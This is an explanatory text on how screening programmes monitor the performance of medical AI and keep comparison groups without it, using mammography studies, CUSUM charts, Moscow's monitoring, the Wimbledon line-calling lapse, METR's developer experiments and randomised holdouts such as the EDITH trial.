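The fastest signal works well when equipment alters the AI's scores for large numbers of healthy women. De Vries and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, found an example by running a commercial product called Mia on mammograms that a Scottish screening service had taken between April 2016 and March 2019. The service had already made its decisions, so the software's results did not affect anyone's care.

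The data covered 55,916 screening attendees, of whom the service had recalled 5.0%. Mia gives each examination a score between 0 and 1, and its vendor had set a recall threshold in advance. At that threshold, Mia would have recalled 48.3% of the 45,444 examinations the researchers kept for testing. Nobody had previously evaluated Mia on this model of X-ray machine.

The vendor then used examinations from the same service to choose a higher threshold, which exposed another problem. On four of the five machines, the share of women whom Mia would have recalled jumped, on dates that differed from machine to machine. The researchers found from the technical information stored with the images that the jumps coincided with an upgrade of the machines' own software. Mia itself had not changed, but its monthly recall rate rose roughly threefold, from between 8.3% and 13.2% before the upgrade to between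 23.8% and 38.6% afterwards.

Using one threshold for images from before the upgrade and a higher one for those after it lowered Mia's overall recall rate to 13.0%. Mia would also have flagged fewer of the cancers found at screening, 91.4% compared with 98.3% at the original threshold. The 13.0% recall rate is still well above the service's 5.0%, but the service's rate reflects two human readings and arbitration. The first human reader alone recalled 5.4% of the same test examinations and found 86.1% of the cancers.

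The human readings also helped to explain the jump. The first reader's monthly recall rate ranged from 3.8% to 6.9% before the upgrade and from 2.5% to 7.9% after it, with little change in accuracy. So it was unlikely that more of the women had something suspicious on their mammograms. If the readers had seen Mia's results, their recall rate might have risen too, making the change harder to interpret. The different upgrade dates would still have linked the jump to the machines, but a service that upgraded all its machines on the same day would not have had that evidence.

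A threefold rise in recalls would be hard to overlook in a working clinic, because it would soon run out of appointments. A change that lowered the scores would be more dangerous, because managers could mistake the fall in recalls for an improvement until interval cancers appeared.

### Two versions of one model in Norway

A model update is easier to study because researchers can run both versions on the same images. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara, a commercial product that rates each examination from 1 to 10, on 117,709 examinations from the Norwegian screening programme. These included 737 cancers found at screening and 200 interval cancers.

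| Share given the top score of 10 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| Cancers found at screening | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Interval cancers | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| Healthy women whom radiologists had recalled | 25.2% | 31.4% |

The new version was clearly better at recognising cancers that radiologists had found, but no better at recognising those found only later. It also gave the top score to more of the healthy women whom radiologists had recalled. The update may have made the software more like a radiologist, with a radiologist's strengths and some of the same false alarms. That would still be useful to a programme that wants to replace one of its two readers, but less useful to one that hopes to find the cancers both readers miss.

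This interpretation depends on the radiologists having worked without AI. Larsen and colleagues do not say this explicitly, but the study design implies it. Two radiologists independently read each mammogram as part of ordinary double reading between 2009 and 2018, and the researchers later ran both versions of the software on the stored images. Version 2.1 only became available for clinical use in December 2024.

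If the radiologists had been using version 1.7, verification bias would have distorted the comparison. Cancers that version 1.7 scored low would have been more likely to become interval cancers, so a new version could have appeared to do better on interval cancers merely by making different mistakes. A programme that has used AI on every mammogram for several years will have only cases read with AI for comparing the next two versions, unless it keeps cases from before then. But those older images come from older machines, so they are a poor guide to how a new version will perform today.

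An auditor who looked only at totals would also miss most of the change in interval cancers. The number given the top score went from 90 to 89 with the new version, but 23 of the 200 cancers gained the top score and 24 lost it, so the update changed the result for nearly a quarter of these women. Among the cancers found at screening, 58 gained the top score and 11 lost it. Both radiologists had rated three of those 11 as at least moderately suspicious.

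Updates can also weaken the link between a product and the evidence for it. The randomised trial by Gommers and colleagues used version 1.7. Women with a score of 10 had two readers, and the others had one. With version 2.1, some women would gain a second reader and others would lose theirs. This change may well improve the results, but the trial did not test it.

### How a CUSUM chart works

A programme that monitors output rates needs a rule for deciding when a change is more than chance. Staff will soon ignore the alarms if they have to investigate every unusual day, but a programme that waits for an extreme day may overlook a moderate change that lasts for months. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which factories have used since the 1950s, adds up small deviations in the same direction and raises an alarm when the total becomes too large.

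To detect a rise, the programme calculates a running total *S* each day:

*S* today = max(0, *S* yesterday + *x* − *μ* − *K*).

Here *x* is today's figure and *μ* is the normal average. The programme subtracts an allowance, *K*, each day so that ordinary variation does not accumulate. The total, *S*, never falls below zero. The programme raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold, *H*, and keeps a second total in the same way to detect falls. A common choice is to set *K* at half the normal standard deviation (the typical size of daily fluctuations) and *H* at four standard deviations.

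Suppose a programme reads 100 mammograms a day and its AI normally clears 90% of them, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. *K* is then 1.5 points and *H* is 12 points. On day 4, an equipment upgrade lowers the AI's scores, and the AI begins to clear about 94.5%.

| Day | Cleared by the AI | Above normal, minus *K* | Running total *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 93% | +1.5 | 1.5 |
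| 3 | 89% | −2.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 95% | +3.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 93% | +1.5 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 96% | +4.5 | 9.5 |
| 7 | 93% | +1.5 | 11.0 |
| 8 | 95% | +3.5 | 14.5 (alarm) |

The alarm goes off on the fifth day of the change. No single day was unusual, since even 96% is only two standard deviations above normal.

The invented change is one and a half standard deviations. Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026) studied a change of the same size in *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis*. They simulated an abrupt drift using real mammograms and monitored the share of cases that an AI system classified as negative. The chart detected the change after five days on average, with 293 days between false alarms. They also found that about 40 cases a day were enough to keep false alarms rare over 60 days. At a small clinic with 25 mammograms a day instead of 100, the standard deviation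 in the example would double to 6 points, and the same change would take about two weeks to detect.

Choosing *K* and *H* involves a trade-off between speed and false alarms. An earlier paper by the same group, *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models* (2024), measured this trade-off by applying a filter that removed noise from the images. The filter raised an AI system's specificity from 83.7% to 87.6%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points.

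| *K* (standard deviations) | *H* (standard deviations) | Average delay | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.1 days | 285 days |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4.1 days | 990 days |
| 1 | 4 | 7.1 days | 14,979 days (41 years) |
| 1 | 5 | 8.9 days | No false alarms occurred |

For a change this large, waiting a few more days seems well worth it, but the delay can be much longer for smaller changes. When the researchers simulated a fall of 0.6 standard deviations, the delay was 26.5 days with a sensitive setting and 424 days with the most cautious one.

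They monitored specificity partly because the collection contained too few cancers to monitor sensitivity. A working programme also sees too few cancers, and it usually doesn't yet know which of the women it cleared are healthy, so in practice it would start by monitoring the share of cases that the AI flags or clears. A CUSUM chart of that share is good at detecting a change that affects everybody's scores. It would almost never detect the loss of one case per 1,000 in the earlier example, because at 100 mammograms a day that loss shifts the daily share by only a thirtieth of a standard deviation.

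The chart also needs an initial period in which the system is working properly, to establish what is normal. In the Scottish data, a chart based on the average from Mia's first weeks would have had a baseline recall rate of nearly 50% if the images had been like that from the beginning. It could have detected the later upgrade, but recognising that the baseline was wrong required knowing that human readers recalled about 5%.

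An alarm does not show what caused it. The AI may be clearing more mammograms because it has got worse, or because a mobile clinic has moved to a town with younger women. Luis and colleagues therefore adjusted their charts for age and sex. The rates of most findings reported by the two products stayed stable, but one product began to report calcification of the aorta, the body's main artery, less often than expected. The researchers ran many charts without correcting for the number of charts, so this alarm and the few others may have been due to chance. As *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends, a hospital should respond to an alarm by investigating its cause, which may need the developer's help as well as the hospital's own staff.

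### Monitoring in Moscow

Regulators require some monitoring of medical devices after sale, but most radiology AI in use lacks robust performance monitoring, according to Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026). Moscow's health department has done much more than most, testing dozens of AI products in the city's clinics since 2020 and repeatedly sending the results to the developers.

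*Implementation of an artificial intelligence-based system for mammography* (Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues, 2026) describes how a programme tested a product from Third Opinion, a company that employs several of the paper's authors. The programme first checked basic functions on four examinations, one of which the software processed incompletely. It then tested accuracy on a fixed set of 100 women, half of whom had cancer. The product failed the first two of these tests and passed the third. It then ran in working clinics, where the programme logged every mammogram that the software failed to analyse fully. An expert radiologist also scored the AI's output on 80 randomly selected cases a month, at the beginning and end of this phase and after each update.

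The fixed test was repeated after every major update, seven times in all. Between the first and the last test, sensitivity rose from 84% to 88% and specificity from 70% to 91%. But sensitivity fell from 90% in the fifth test to 81% in the sixth, so the newer version found four or five fewer of the 50 cancers. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the sixth result ran from 69% to 93%, and it is hard to know whether the update would also have missed more cancers in the clinics.

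In June 2023 the product entered Moscow's compulsory health insurance programme. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (2025) reports that the insurance began to pay for AI readings as a new service when another mammography product, Celsus, entered the same system in January 2023. "Compulsory" describes the insurance, and neither paper reports that clinics had to use AI, so Moscow is an example of monitoring at scale rather than under compulsory use.

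After Third Opinion's product entered the insurance programme, the monitors spent nine months comparing its assessments with those of the radiologists who read the same mammograms. Critical disagreements occurred in an average of 0.08% of cases across 547,909 mammograms. This low rate may partly reflect automation bias, because the radiologists were using the AI as decision support. An expert reviewed the critical disagreements and agreed with the AI in 32.2% of them on average and with the radiologists in 49.9%, so neither was a good substitute for the truth.

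Because the expert reviewed only disagreements, the review could not find cancers that both the AI and the radiologist had missed. The earlier review of randomly selected cases was better in this respect, but it was still not independent because the expert was checking the AI's answers instead of reading the mammograms first.

The Celsus study illustrates another weakness of relying on an expert to score the AI. The AI's monthly score dropped in months 15 and 16 of monitoring, and the researchers attributed this to the replacement of the expert who awarded the scores. If both experts had scored the same cases for a month before the handover, their scores could have shown how much of the drop was due to the change of expert. Moscow has also published the 100 cases it used to test Celsus. This helps other researchers, but a developer could now train a product on those cases, so a high score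 on them is weaker evidence than it used to be.

The programme was good at finding technical faults, as shown by the fall from 9.0% to 1.0% in the share of examinations that Celsus failed to fully process. It was much less able to show whether women were better off, and neither study reports interval cancers or any other patient outcomes.

### A silent failure at Wimbledon

A system can also fail suddenly without anyone noticing. Wimbledon replaced its line judges with electronic line calling in 2025. Cameras track the ball, and an automated voice calls "out" if it lands outside the court and makes no call if it lands in.

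On 6 July, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was playing Sonay Kartal on Centre Court when operators mistakenly switched off the line-calling system on part of one side of the court. According to the BBC's *'Human error'*, it stayed off for a whole game and missed three calls. The umpire, who did not know it was off, called two of them. On the third, a shot by Kartal landed well out and nobody called it. Pavlyuchenkova stopped playing, and the umpire halted the match to check whether the system was working.

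A correct call would have given Pavlyuchenkova the game. Instead, the umpire ordered the players to replay the point, and Kartal won it and the game. Pavlyuchenkova still won the match. The organisers first announced that the system had been off for one point, and learned only after further investigation that it had been off for the entire game.

The rules required the umpire to make the call if the system failed to make one. But the system was also silent when a ball was in, so the umpire had no clear sign that it had failed. Pavlyuchenkova said that the umpire admitted after the match to seeing the ball land out. If so, the umpire could still judge the shot, but hesitated to make the call because the system was supposed to make it.

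When Wimbledon removed its line judges, it also removed other checks. Players could no longer challenge a call, and the Associated Press (2025) reported that the organisers had scrapped the replay review that might have settled the point. The remaining safeguard depended on a player being willing to stop mid-rally.

Two days later the system made the opposite mistake. In a quarter-final between Taylor Fritz and Karen Khachanov, the automated voice called "fault" on a shot that had landed in (RNZ, 2025). The players had to replay that point too, but everyone on court had heard the call and could question it immediately.

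In breast screening, further tests usually expose a false alarm within weeks, but a wrongly cleared mammogram looks like any other normal result.

The organisers responded by removing the operators' ability to switch off the ball tracking, according to Sky Sports' *Wimbledon officials apologise to players after line-calling technology turned off* (2025). That prevents this particular mistake. A light showing the umpire that the system is running would also help detect power cuts and broken cameras. A clinic can do the equivalent by counting the mammograms for which the AI has returned no result, as Moscow did. None of these measures would expose a system that is running normally but giving wrong answers. Detecting that requires a separate measurement of the same thing, which is why aviation authorities check the height of some aircraft with equipment that does not rely on the aircraft's own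 altimeters.

Monitoring systems can also fail silently. The platform that Luis and colleagues tested kept raw data for 30 days. At one of the two hospital trusts, the researchers tried to extract the data after that period, and the records they needed to check the AI's inputs and outputs were gone.

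## Comparison groups left over from partial adoption

A programme that never planned to keep a human baseline may still have one. It has records from before it adopted AI, some clinics may not have switched yet, and people occasionally have to work without the software when it breaks down. These comparisons take little extra work because people have already done the unaided cases, but nobody matched the groups. An analyst has to find out why some cases went without AI and whether the reason also affects the results.

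### Records from before adoption

Old records give a fair comparison if the patients, equipment and staff have hardly changed since, or if the analyst can correct for the changes. They are most useful when a clinic has kept the images as well as the readers' decisions, because software can then read the same cases. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (2023) reports such a comparison, using 275,900 screening cases from 2009 to 2019 at seven British and Hungarian sites. The software was a version of Mia, the product used in the Scottish study.

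First readers judged every mammogram in the archive alone, but second readers could look at the first reader's opinion. The archive therefore contains less independent human judgement than its size suggests, and it cannot show how well the second readers would have done without that help.

The same verification bias as in the Danish study also made the archive's original readers look better than they were. Again, the result depends on which cancers researchers include. Mia flagged 88.2% of the cancers found at screening, and the first reader flagged 90.3%. But of the 373 interval cancers, Mia flagged 111 and the first reader flagged 26.

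How long such records stay useful depends on how much the equipment changes. British women have a mammogram every three years, so the count of interval cancers for a year's readings is not complete until those readings are three years old. A minor equipment change after that may not make the records much less useful. The Scottish upgrade hardly affected the human reader's recall rate, though it changed Mia's greatly. Replacing X-ray film with digital images was a much bigger change, and US clinics made it while adopting an earlier kind of mammography software.

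### Early and late adopters in American mammography

Computer-aided detection software marks spots on a mammogram, and the radiologist decides whether each one matters. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1998 after promising studies on test mammograms. In 2001, American radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare raised its payment for the software in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

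While adoption was incomplete, researchers could compare clinics that had the software with clinics that did not. This comparison is fair if a clinic's reasons for adopting the software have nothing to do with how well its radiologists already read mammograms, or if the analyst can adjust for the differences. It becomes impossible once every clinic has the software, and it may become misleading before then if the last clinics to adopt it are unusual.

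The first large study of this kind covered 222,135 women and 429,345 mammograms at 43 facilities in Washington State, New Hampshire and Colorado between 1998 and 2002. Seven facilities adopted the software during those years. The researchers could compare these seven with their own earlier results and with the 36 facilities that never used the software.

| | 36 facilities that never used it | Seven adopters, before | Seven adopters, after |
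|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 313,259 | 84,900 | 31,186 |
| Sensitivity | 83.7% | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 89.2% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Recall rate | 11.2% | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.70 | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The adopters' sensitivity rose by 3.6 percentage points after the change, but it was only 0.3 points higher than the other facilities'. Neither difference is good evidence of a benefit, because only 156 women with cancer had mammograms at the adopting facilities after the change. The 95% confidence interval for the adopters' sensitivity ran from 77% to 89%. The researchers estimated that a proper test would take about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with the software.

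The last row shows how easily a comparison between clinics can mislead. Clinics that adopted the software found fewer cancers per 1,000 mammograms with it than non-adopting clinics did, but they had also found fewer before adopting it. Women at the non-adopting clinics were older and less likely to have had a recent mammogram, so there were probably more cancers to find.

The evidence on false alarms is stronger. The adopters' recall rate started low but rose well above that of the non-adopters, and a return to normal would not explain a rise that large. Biopsies also rose by about 20%. Records from the seven adopters alone would have shown both increases, but not that the recall rate had risen above what was usual elsewhere.

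A larger follow-up suggests the software did less harm. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, the study covered 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centres up to 2006, and 25 of those centres used the software. At the centres that adopted it, specificity fell only from 91.9% to 91.4%, and sensitivity did not change. The three-point fall in specificity at the first seven facilities may partly reflect which facilities adopted early.

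### Radiologists who worked both ways

A later study had more data and could better account for differences between radiologists. It covered digital mammograms from 323,973 women at 66 facilities between 2003 and 2009. The 271 radiologists read 495,818 examinations with the software and 129,807 without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Specificity was almost identical, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way.

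Of these radiologists, 82 always used the software, 82 never did, and 107 used it at some sites but not at others. Comparing each of the 107 with themselves removes differences in ability between radiologists. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with the software and 89.6% without it. After adjustment for the women's age, ethnicity and time since their last mammogram, the odds of finding a cancer were about half as high with the software (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97).

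This comparison is fair if the women's images were equally difficult to read at both kinds of site. The researchers could not rule out that radiologists used the software more for harder cases, and they advised caution because this was a subgroup analysis.

The number of cancers was also small. The 107 radiologists read 45,990 examinations without the software. If cancer was as common in these as in all the unaided examinations, they included about 226 cancers, and the 6.3-point gap amounts to about 14 of them. The study is good evidence that the software brought no large benefit, but much weaker evidence that it caused radiologists to miss cancers.

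A radiologist who uses the software at one clinic may bring habits from it to another, which probably worked in the software's favour. If years with the software had weakened the 107 radiologists' skills, their unaided results would have been worse than those of radiologists who had never used it, and the software would have looked better. Comparing the same radiologists with and without the software therefore cannot measure skill loss, because the loss would affect both sets of results.

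The chance to make the comparison was already disappearing. The typical radiologist among the 107 used the software for 93% of examinations. By 2012, 83% of all screening mammograms in the registry network that supplied the data were digital and read with the software.

### Why the evidence came late

Developers could assemble test mammograms before any clinic used the software, but researchers could measure its effect on ordinary screening only after clinics had used it and the outcomes were known. The first study covered mammograms through 2002, its registries reported in 2005 which clinics had used the software, and its results came out in 2007. The larger study of digital mammograms appeared in 2015, 13 years after Medicare raised its payment. By then Americans were spending more than $400 million a year on the software.

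A planned trial can produce an answer sooner, but it has to make the relevant comparison. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a randomised British trial with 31,057 women, compared one reader using the software with two readers. That comparison suited a programme with double reading, but in American clinics one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, and the trial did not show whether that radiologist did better with the software or without it.

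If Medicare had required the software for every mammogram in 2002, instead of paying extra for it, the later study would have had neither its 129,807 unaided examinations nor its comparison of the same 107 radiologists with and without the software. Analysts would have had to compare the 85.3% of cancers that radiologists found with the software in that study against older records, such as the first study, in which radiologists without it found about 83%, mostly on film.

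The unaided readings from the same later years had a sensitivity of 87.3%, which suggests that the two-point gain came from something other than the software, perhaps the move to digital images. A manager with only the older baseline could reasonably have credited the software, and under a national mandate there would have been no current unaided readings to correct that mistake. The two studies drew on partly different registries, so the figures are only a rough guide to what a mandate would have produced.

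### Staged rollouts

A programme that introduces AI one clinic at a time can use the clinics still waiting as a comparison. The usual method, called difference in differences, subtracts the change at the waiting clinics from the change at those that have switched:

estimated effect = (after − before, with AI) − (after − before, without AI).

The results of the two groups must be likely to have changed by the same amount if neither had adopted AI, though they can differ at the start. This is doubtful if managers introduce AI first in the clinics with the newest machines or the worst staff shortages. Choosing the order at random would remove this problem.

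The calculation can also be useful where a programme has adopted AI for only some patients. The decision in New South Wales covers first screens, so the programme can use women returning for later screens as a comparison for as long as two people read their mammograms. It can compare how the two groups' results change over time. Comparing the results directly would be pointless, since Australian women are almost three times as likely to be recalled after a first screen as after a later one.

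In an invented example, interval cancers rise from 18 to 21 per 10,000 women after first screens, and from 15 to 18 after later ones. Both rates rise by three, so the estimated effect of the software is zero. If the rate after later screens had stayed at 15, the software would be a plausible cause of the rise after first screens, but a change in the women coming for their first screen could also explain it.

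No new comparisons of this kind are possible once the last group switches. Outcomes for women screened before then will continue to arrive for another two or three years, so the programme should record which women had two human readers and on what date.

### Kentucky's law on risk scores

Kentucky's 2011 law on pretrial risk scores, which estimate the chance that a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime, applied to the whole state at once. No courts were left outside the law, so the natural comparison was between decisions made before and after it.

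The economist Megan Stevenson made this comparison. According to the summary by Stevenson and Doleac (2018), the release rate for defendants with low or moderate risk scores rose by only 4 percentage points, compared with the 37 points it would have risen if judges had followed the tool's recommendations. Stevenson also found that the change faded as judges returned to their old habits, so an evaluation that stopped after a few months would have overstated the lasting effect.

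A before-and-after comparison mixes the AI's effect with the effects of everything else that changed at the same time, unless the analyst can measure those other changes and adjust for them. Studies of doctors' skill at colonoscopy before and after AI have the same weakness. Kentucky's *House Bill 463* also introduced new rules on drug courts, repeat offenders, probation and parole, according to the legislature's record. Some of these could have changed who came before a judge, or how defendants behaved after release. The 4 points are therefore better evidence about the effect of the whole law than about the effect of the score.

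Even the date of the requirement is uncertain. The Kentucky Department of Public Advocacy (2020), which represents defendants who cannot afford a lawyer, notes that nothing in the 2011 law explicitly required judges to use the score in release decisions. An amendment that took effect in July 2012 added that requirement. A year later, judges in all 120 counties began using a different risk tool on the same day. An analyst studying the 2011 law therefore had only a short period to examine before the next change, and no county where judges still worked without a score.

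Comparing periods can also mislead when recent cases have had less follow-up, as happened in the new tool's first evaluation. In *Results from the First Six Months of the Public Safety Assessment* (2014), the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, the foundation behind the tool, announced that crime among released defendants had fallen by close to 15%, even though judges were releasing more people. Stevenson traced this fall to cases that the courts had not yet resolved. A defendant whose case is still open may yet be arrested for another crime, so recent cases look better than old ones. Screening programmes face the same problem with interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds.

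Judges departed from the tool's recommendations so often that decisions after 2011 still contained a lot of human judgement. But the judges had seen the scores, so these decisions cannot serve as an independent baseline.

### Outages

When software fails for a day, the people on duty produce unaided work on current cases. The comparison is fair only if the failure is unrelated to the cases. A power cut would usually meet this condition, but a breakdown caused by images from a new machine would not. Staff must also work as usual, because postponing difficult cases until the software returns would make their results look too good.

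Cases that the software cannot process make a poor comparison group, even though people always have to read them alone, as they would during an outage. They differ from other cases in whatever way made the software unable to read them. The multi-site study of Mia excluded such cases.

Each new outage involves current patients and equipment, so data from outages does not go out of date the way old records do. But the people working through an outage are used to the software and may have had no warning, like the umpire at Wimbledon. Their results are useful for judging whether the service could cope without AI, though they may be a poor guide to how well the same people would work after a few weeks of practice without it.

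The main difficulty is that outages are short. At a service reading 100 mammograms a day, with eight cancers per 1,000, a day's outage would include fewer than one cancer on average. It would take 195 days without the software to reach 156 cancers, which was too few for the American researchers. A programme can learn from a short outage how much slower its staff are and whether they recall many more women, but not how many cancers they miss.

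### When people refuse to work without AI

An unaided group can also disappear because people do not want to be in it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, encountered this problem while measuring whether AI makes software developers faster. The developers were working on their own open-source projects, and no law or employer required them to use AI, but many had come to prefer working with it.

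METR's first experiment ran from February to June 2025 and, according to Fortune, involved 16 developers. It randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without AI, and those done with AI took 19% longer. A second experiment began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero.

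METR does not trust these figures, mainly because more developers were declining to take part and participants were choosing their tasks selectively. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks. Five are ordinary and take ten hours each without AI and nine with it. The other five suit AI much better and take 20 hours each without it and two with it. Across all ten, AI cuts the average from 15 hours to 5.5, a saving of 63%. If the developer submits only the ordinary tasks to the experiment, the measured saving is 10%. Random assignment does not correct this, because the other five tasks never enter the experiment.

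People can also abandon tasks after being assigned to do them without AI. Some of METR's developers were less likely to finish these tasks than ones where they could use AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the longest unaided tasks, the remaining unaided work looks faster than it should, which again makes AI look less useful.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the time AI saves. That seems likely, but it assumes developers know which tasks AI will speed up. In the first experiment, they expected AI to make them faster, but it made them slower. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so some developers may have refused because of the money, although its interviews and surveys suggest that developers' higher expectations of AI were the main reason.

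The same problem can affect comparisons with late adopters. Once nearly everyone uses AI, the few who still work without it may be those who gain least from it, so the comparison could be badly misleading. The 107 American radiologists are more informative in this respect, because whether they used the software seems to have depended largely on where they were working that day.

METR is considering shorter experiments, possibly with higher pay, and experiments in which it chooses the tasks. Choosing the tasks would stop developers from holding back the ones that suit AI, but the tasks might not resemble their normal work. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. It expects this to reduce selection among tasks but worsen selection among developers, since someone unwilling to do half of the work without AI is unlikely to agree to do all of it without AI.

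## Random holdouts: design, size and justification

In the comparison groups left over from partial adoption, something other than chance decided which cases went without AI. A programme can avoid this weakness by using a holdout, a randomly chosen share of cases that it handles without the AI system while using the system on all the others. Because only chance separates the two groups, they should have similar patients, equipment and staff, so a difference in results too large to be luck must come from the AI.

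A trial before launch also assigns cases at random, but it ends when the programme decides whether to adopt the AI, and its results describe the software, machines and staff of that time. A staged rollout in random order has the same limit, because everybody has the AI by the end. A pilot tests the system at a few sites, often without a random comparison, to see whether it works in practice. Patients who opt out of AI also supply cases without it, but because they chose to opt out, they may differ from other patients in age, health or trust in doctors.

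### EDITH's control arm

The large British screening trial that got under way in November 2026 is already close to a holdout in most respects. It is called EDITH, short for Early Detection using Information Technology in Health. According to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), its entry in a public register of trials, the researchers plan to include 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres. They randomise clinic days instead of individual women. All the women who attend a centre on a given day have their mammograms read in one of three ways, each equally likely:

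- In the control arm, two people read each mammogram without AI, as they do now.
- In the replacement arm, one person reads the mammogram and the AI acts as the second reader.
- In the triage arm, the AI reads first. One person then reads the mammograms that it rates as low-risk and two people read the others, knowing the AI's result.

The researchers also randomly assign one AI product to each centre. Some mammograms, such as those of women with breast implants, are unsuitable for the AI, so two people always read them. The researchers still count these women in their randomly assigned arm, because moving them to the control arm would mean the arms were no longer comparable.

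Women take part unless they opt out. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) explains that if a woman opts out by the time of her appointment, two people will read her mammogram without AI. She gets the same care as women in the control arm, but the researchers leave her out of the results. Each centre starts with a short period when two people read every mammogram and may take the AI's result into account. This period lets staff get used to the software, but the researchers can't use it to measure unaided reading.

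One of the trial's registered aims is to develop a way of monitoring the AI after a national rollout. The control arm would be an obvious basis for this, but the register entry does not commit the National Health Service (NHS) to keeping it. The Health Research Authority's summary, *EDITH*, gives the study a duration of just under four years, and recruitment is due to end in November 2028. By then about 30 centres will have a working way to assign clinic days at random. The NHS could keep using it, but have two people read without AI on one day in 50 instead of one in three. Zhang (2026), in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, writes that the NHS will change its procedure only if the evidence shows AI-assisted reading to be as safe and effective as current practice. A permanent holdout would let the NHS keep checking this after the change.

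Finding the readers would be harder than finding a method. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes EDITH but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. However, a small holdout needs few extra readers. In a programme with two million screens a year where AI has replaced one of the two readers, a 2% holdout requires 40,000 extra human readings, compared with two million if two people read every screen.

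### How many women a holdout needs

The size of a holdout depends on the smallest difference that the programme wants to be able to detect. Suppose unaided readers find 8 cancers per 1,000 women and readers with AI find 9. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting such a difference if it exists. They also usually accept a 5% risk of a false positive, counting errors in both directions. For two equal groups with rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of women needed in each is approximately

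*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The constant 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 0.008 and 0.009, the formula gives about 132,000 women per group.

A holdout can be smaller than this because the programme already uses AI for everyone else. If the AI group is so large that its rate has almost no random error, its term drops out of the formula, and the holdout needs only about 62,000 women. A 2% holdout from two million annual screens adds 40,000 women a year, so it reaches that number in about 19 months.

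The same 2% holdout would detect some differences much sooner than others. The interval cancer rates below come from the trial by Gommers and colleagues, and the other rates are illustrative.

| Outcome | Without AI | With AI | Women needed in the holdout | Time to fill it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 50 per 1,000 | 40 per 1,000 | 3,700 | 5 weeks |
| Cancers found at screening | 8 per 1,000 | 9 per 1,000 | 62,000 | 19 months |
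| Interval cancers | 1.76 per 1,000 | 1.55 per 1,000 | 313,000 | Nearly 8 years |

The interval cancer rate takes the longest to measure, but it is probably the most informative about patients. Finding more cancers at screening is not always a benefit, because some of them would never have caused harm. A lower interval cancer rate is better evidence that the programme is catching dangerous tumours in time. However, filling the holdout would take nearly eight years, and the programme would then have to wait for the last women's interval cancers to appear. A small holdout is therefore a reasonable way to keep a current estimate of recalls and detected cancers, but a poor way to detect modest changes in interval cancers.

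The size of the screened population also affects how long a holdout takes. New South Wales screens about 330,000 women a year, so a 2% holdout there would take more than nine years to reach 62,000 women. The state could hold out a larger share or pool its results with the rest of Australia.

EDITH's three arms will have about 220,000 women each, well above 132,000. This may be partly because the researchers want to rule out more than two additional recalls per 1,000 women. If about 5% of women are recalled, as in the Scottish service, that takes about 186,000 women per arm. For cancer detection, the register entry also describes the hypothesis to be rejected as a difference of less than 1 cancer per 1,000, instead of no difference. Taken literally, this means an AI system that found exactly one more cancer per 1,000 would be very unlikely to pass, however many women took part.

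### What to randomise, for how long and with which staff

Randomising individual cases gives the most information per case, but readers would have to keep switching between working with and without the AI. Randomising whole clinics is simpler to run, but clinics differ in their patients and staff, so a few unusual ones could distort the result. Clinic days, as in EDITH, are a good compromise. Researchers calculate how much larger a study must be when it randomises groups by multiplying its size by

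1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *m* is the number of people in each group and *ρ* measures how much more alike people in the same group are than people in different groups. If *ρ* is 0.0005, clinic days with 60 women each raise the required holdout from 62,000 to about 64,000. Whole centres with 20,000 women each would raise it to about 685,000. The values are invented, and *ρ* would differ between days and centres, but even a slight similarity matters a great deal when the groups are large.

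A programme can run a small holdout all the time or a larger one in bursts. A permanent holdout always includes current cases and can reveal a gradual change that nobody was expecting. A burst is better for checking a particular event, such as a new software version. If the programme held out 10% of women after an update, the AI group would be only nine times as large as the holdout, so the holdout would need about 70,000 women. It would reach that number in a little over four months. The programme could also combine the two designs, holding out 2% in ordinary times and 10% after a major change.

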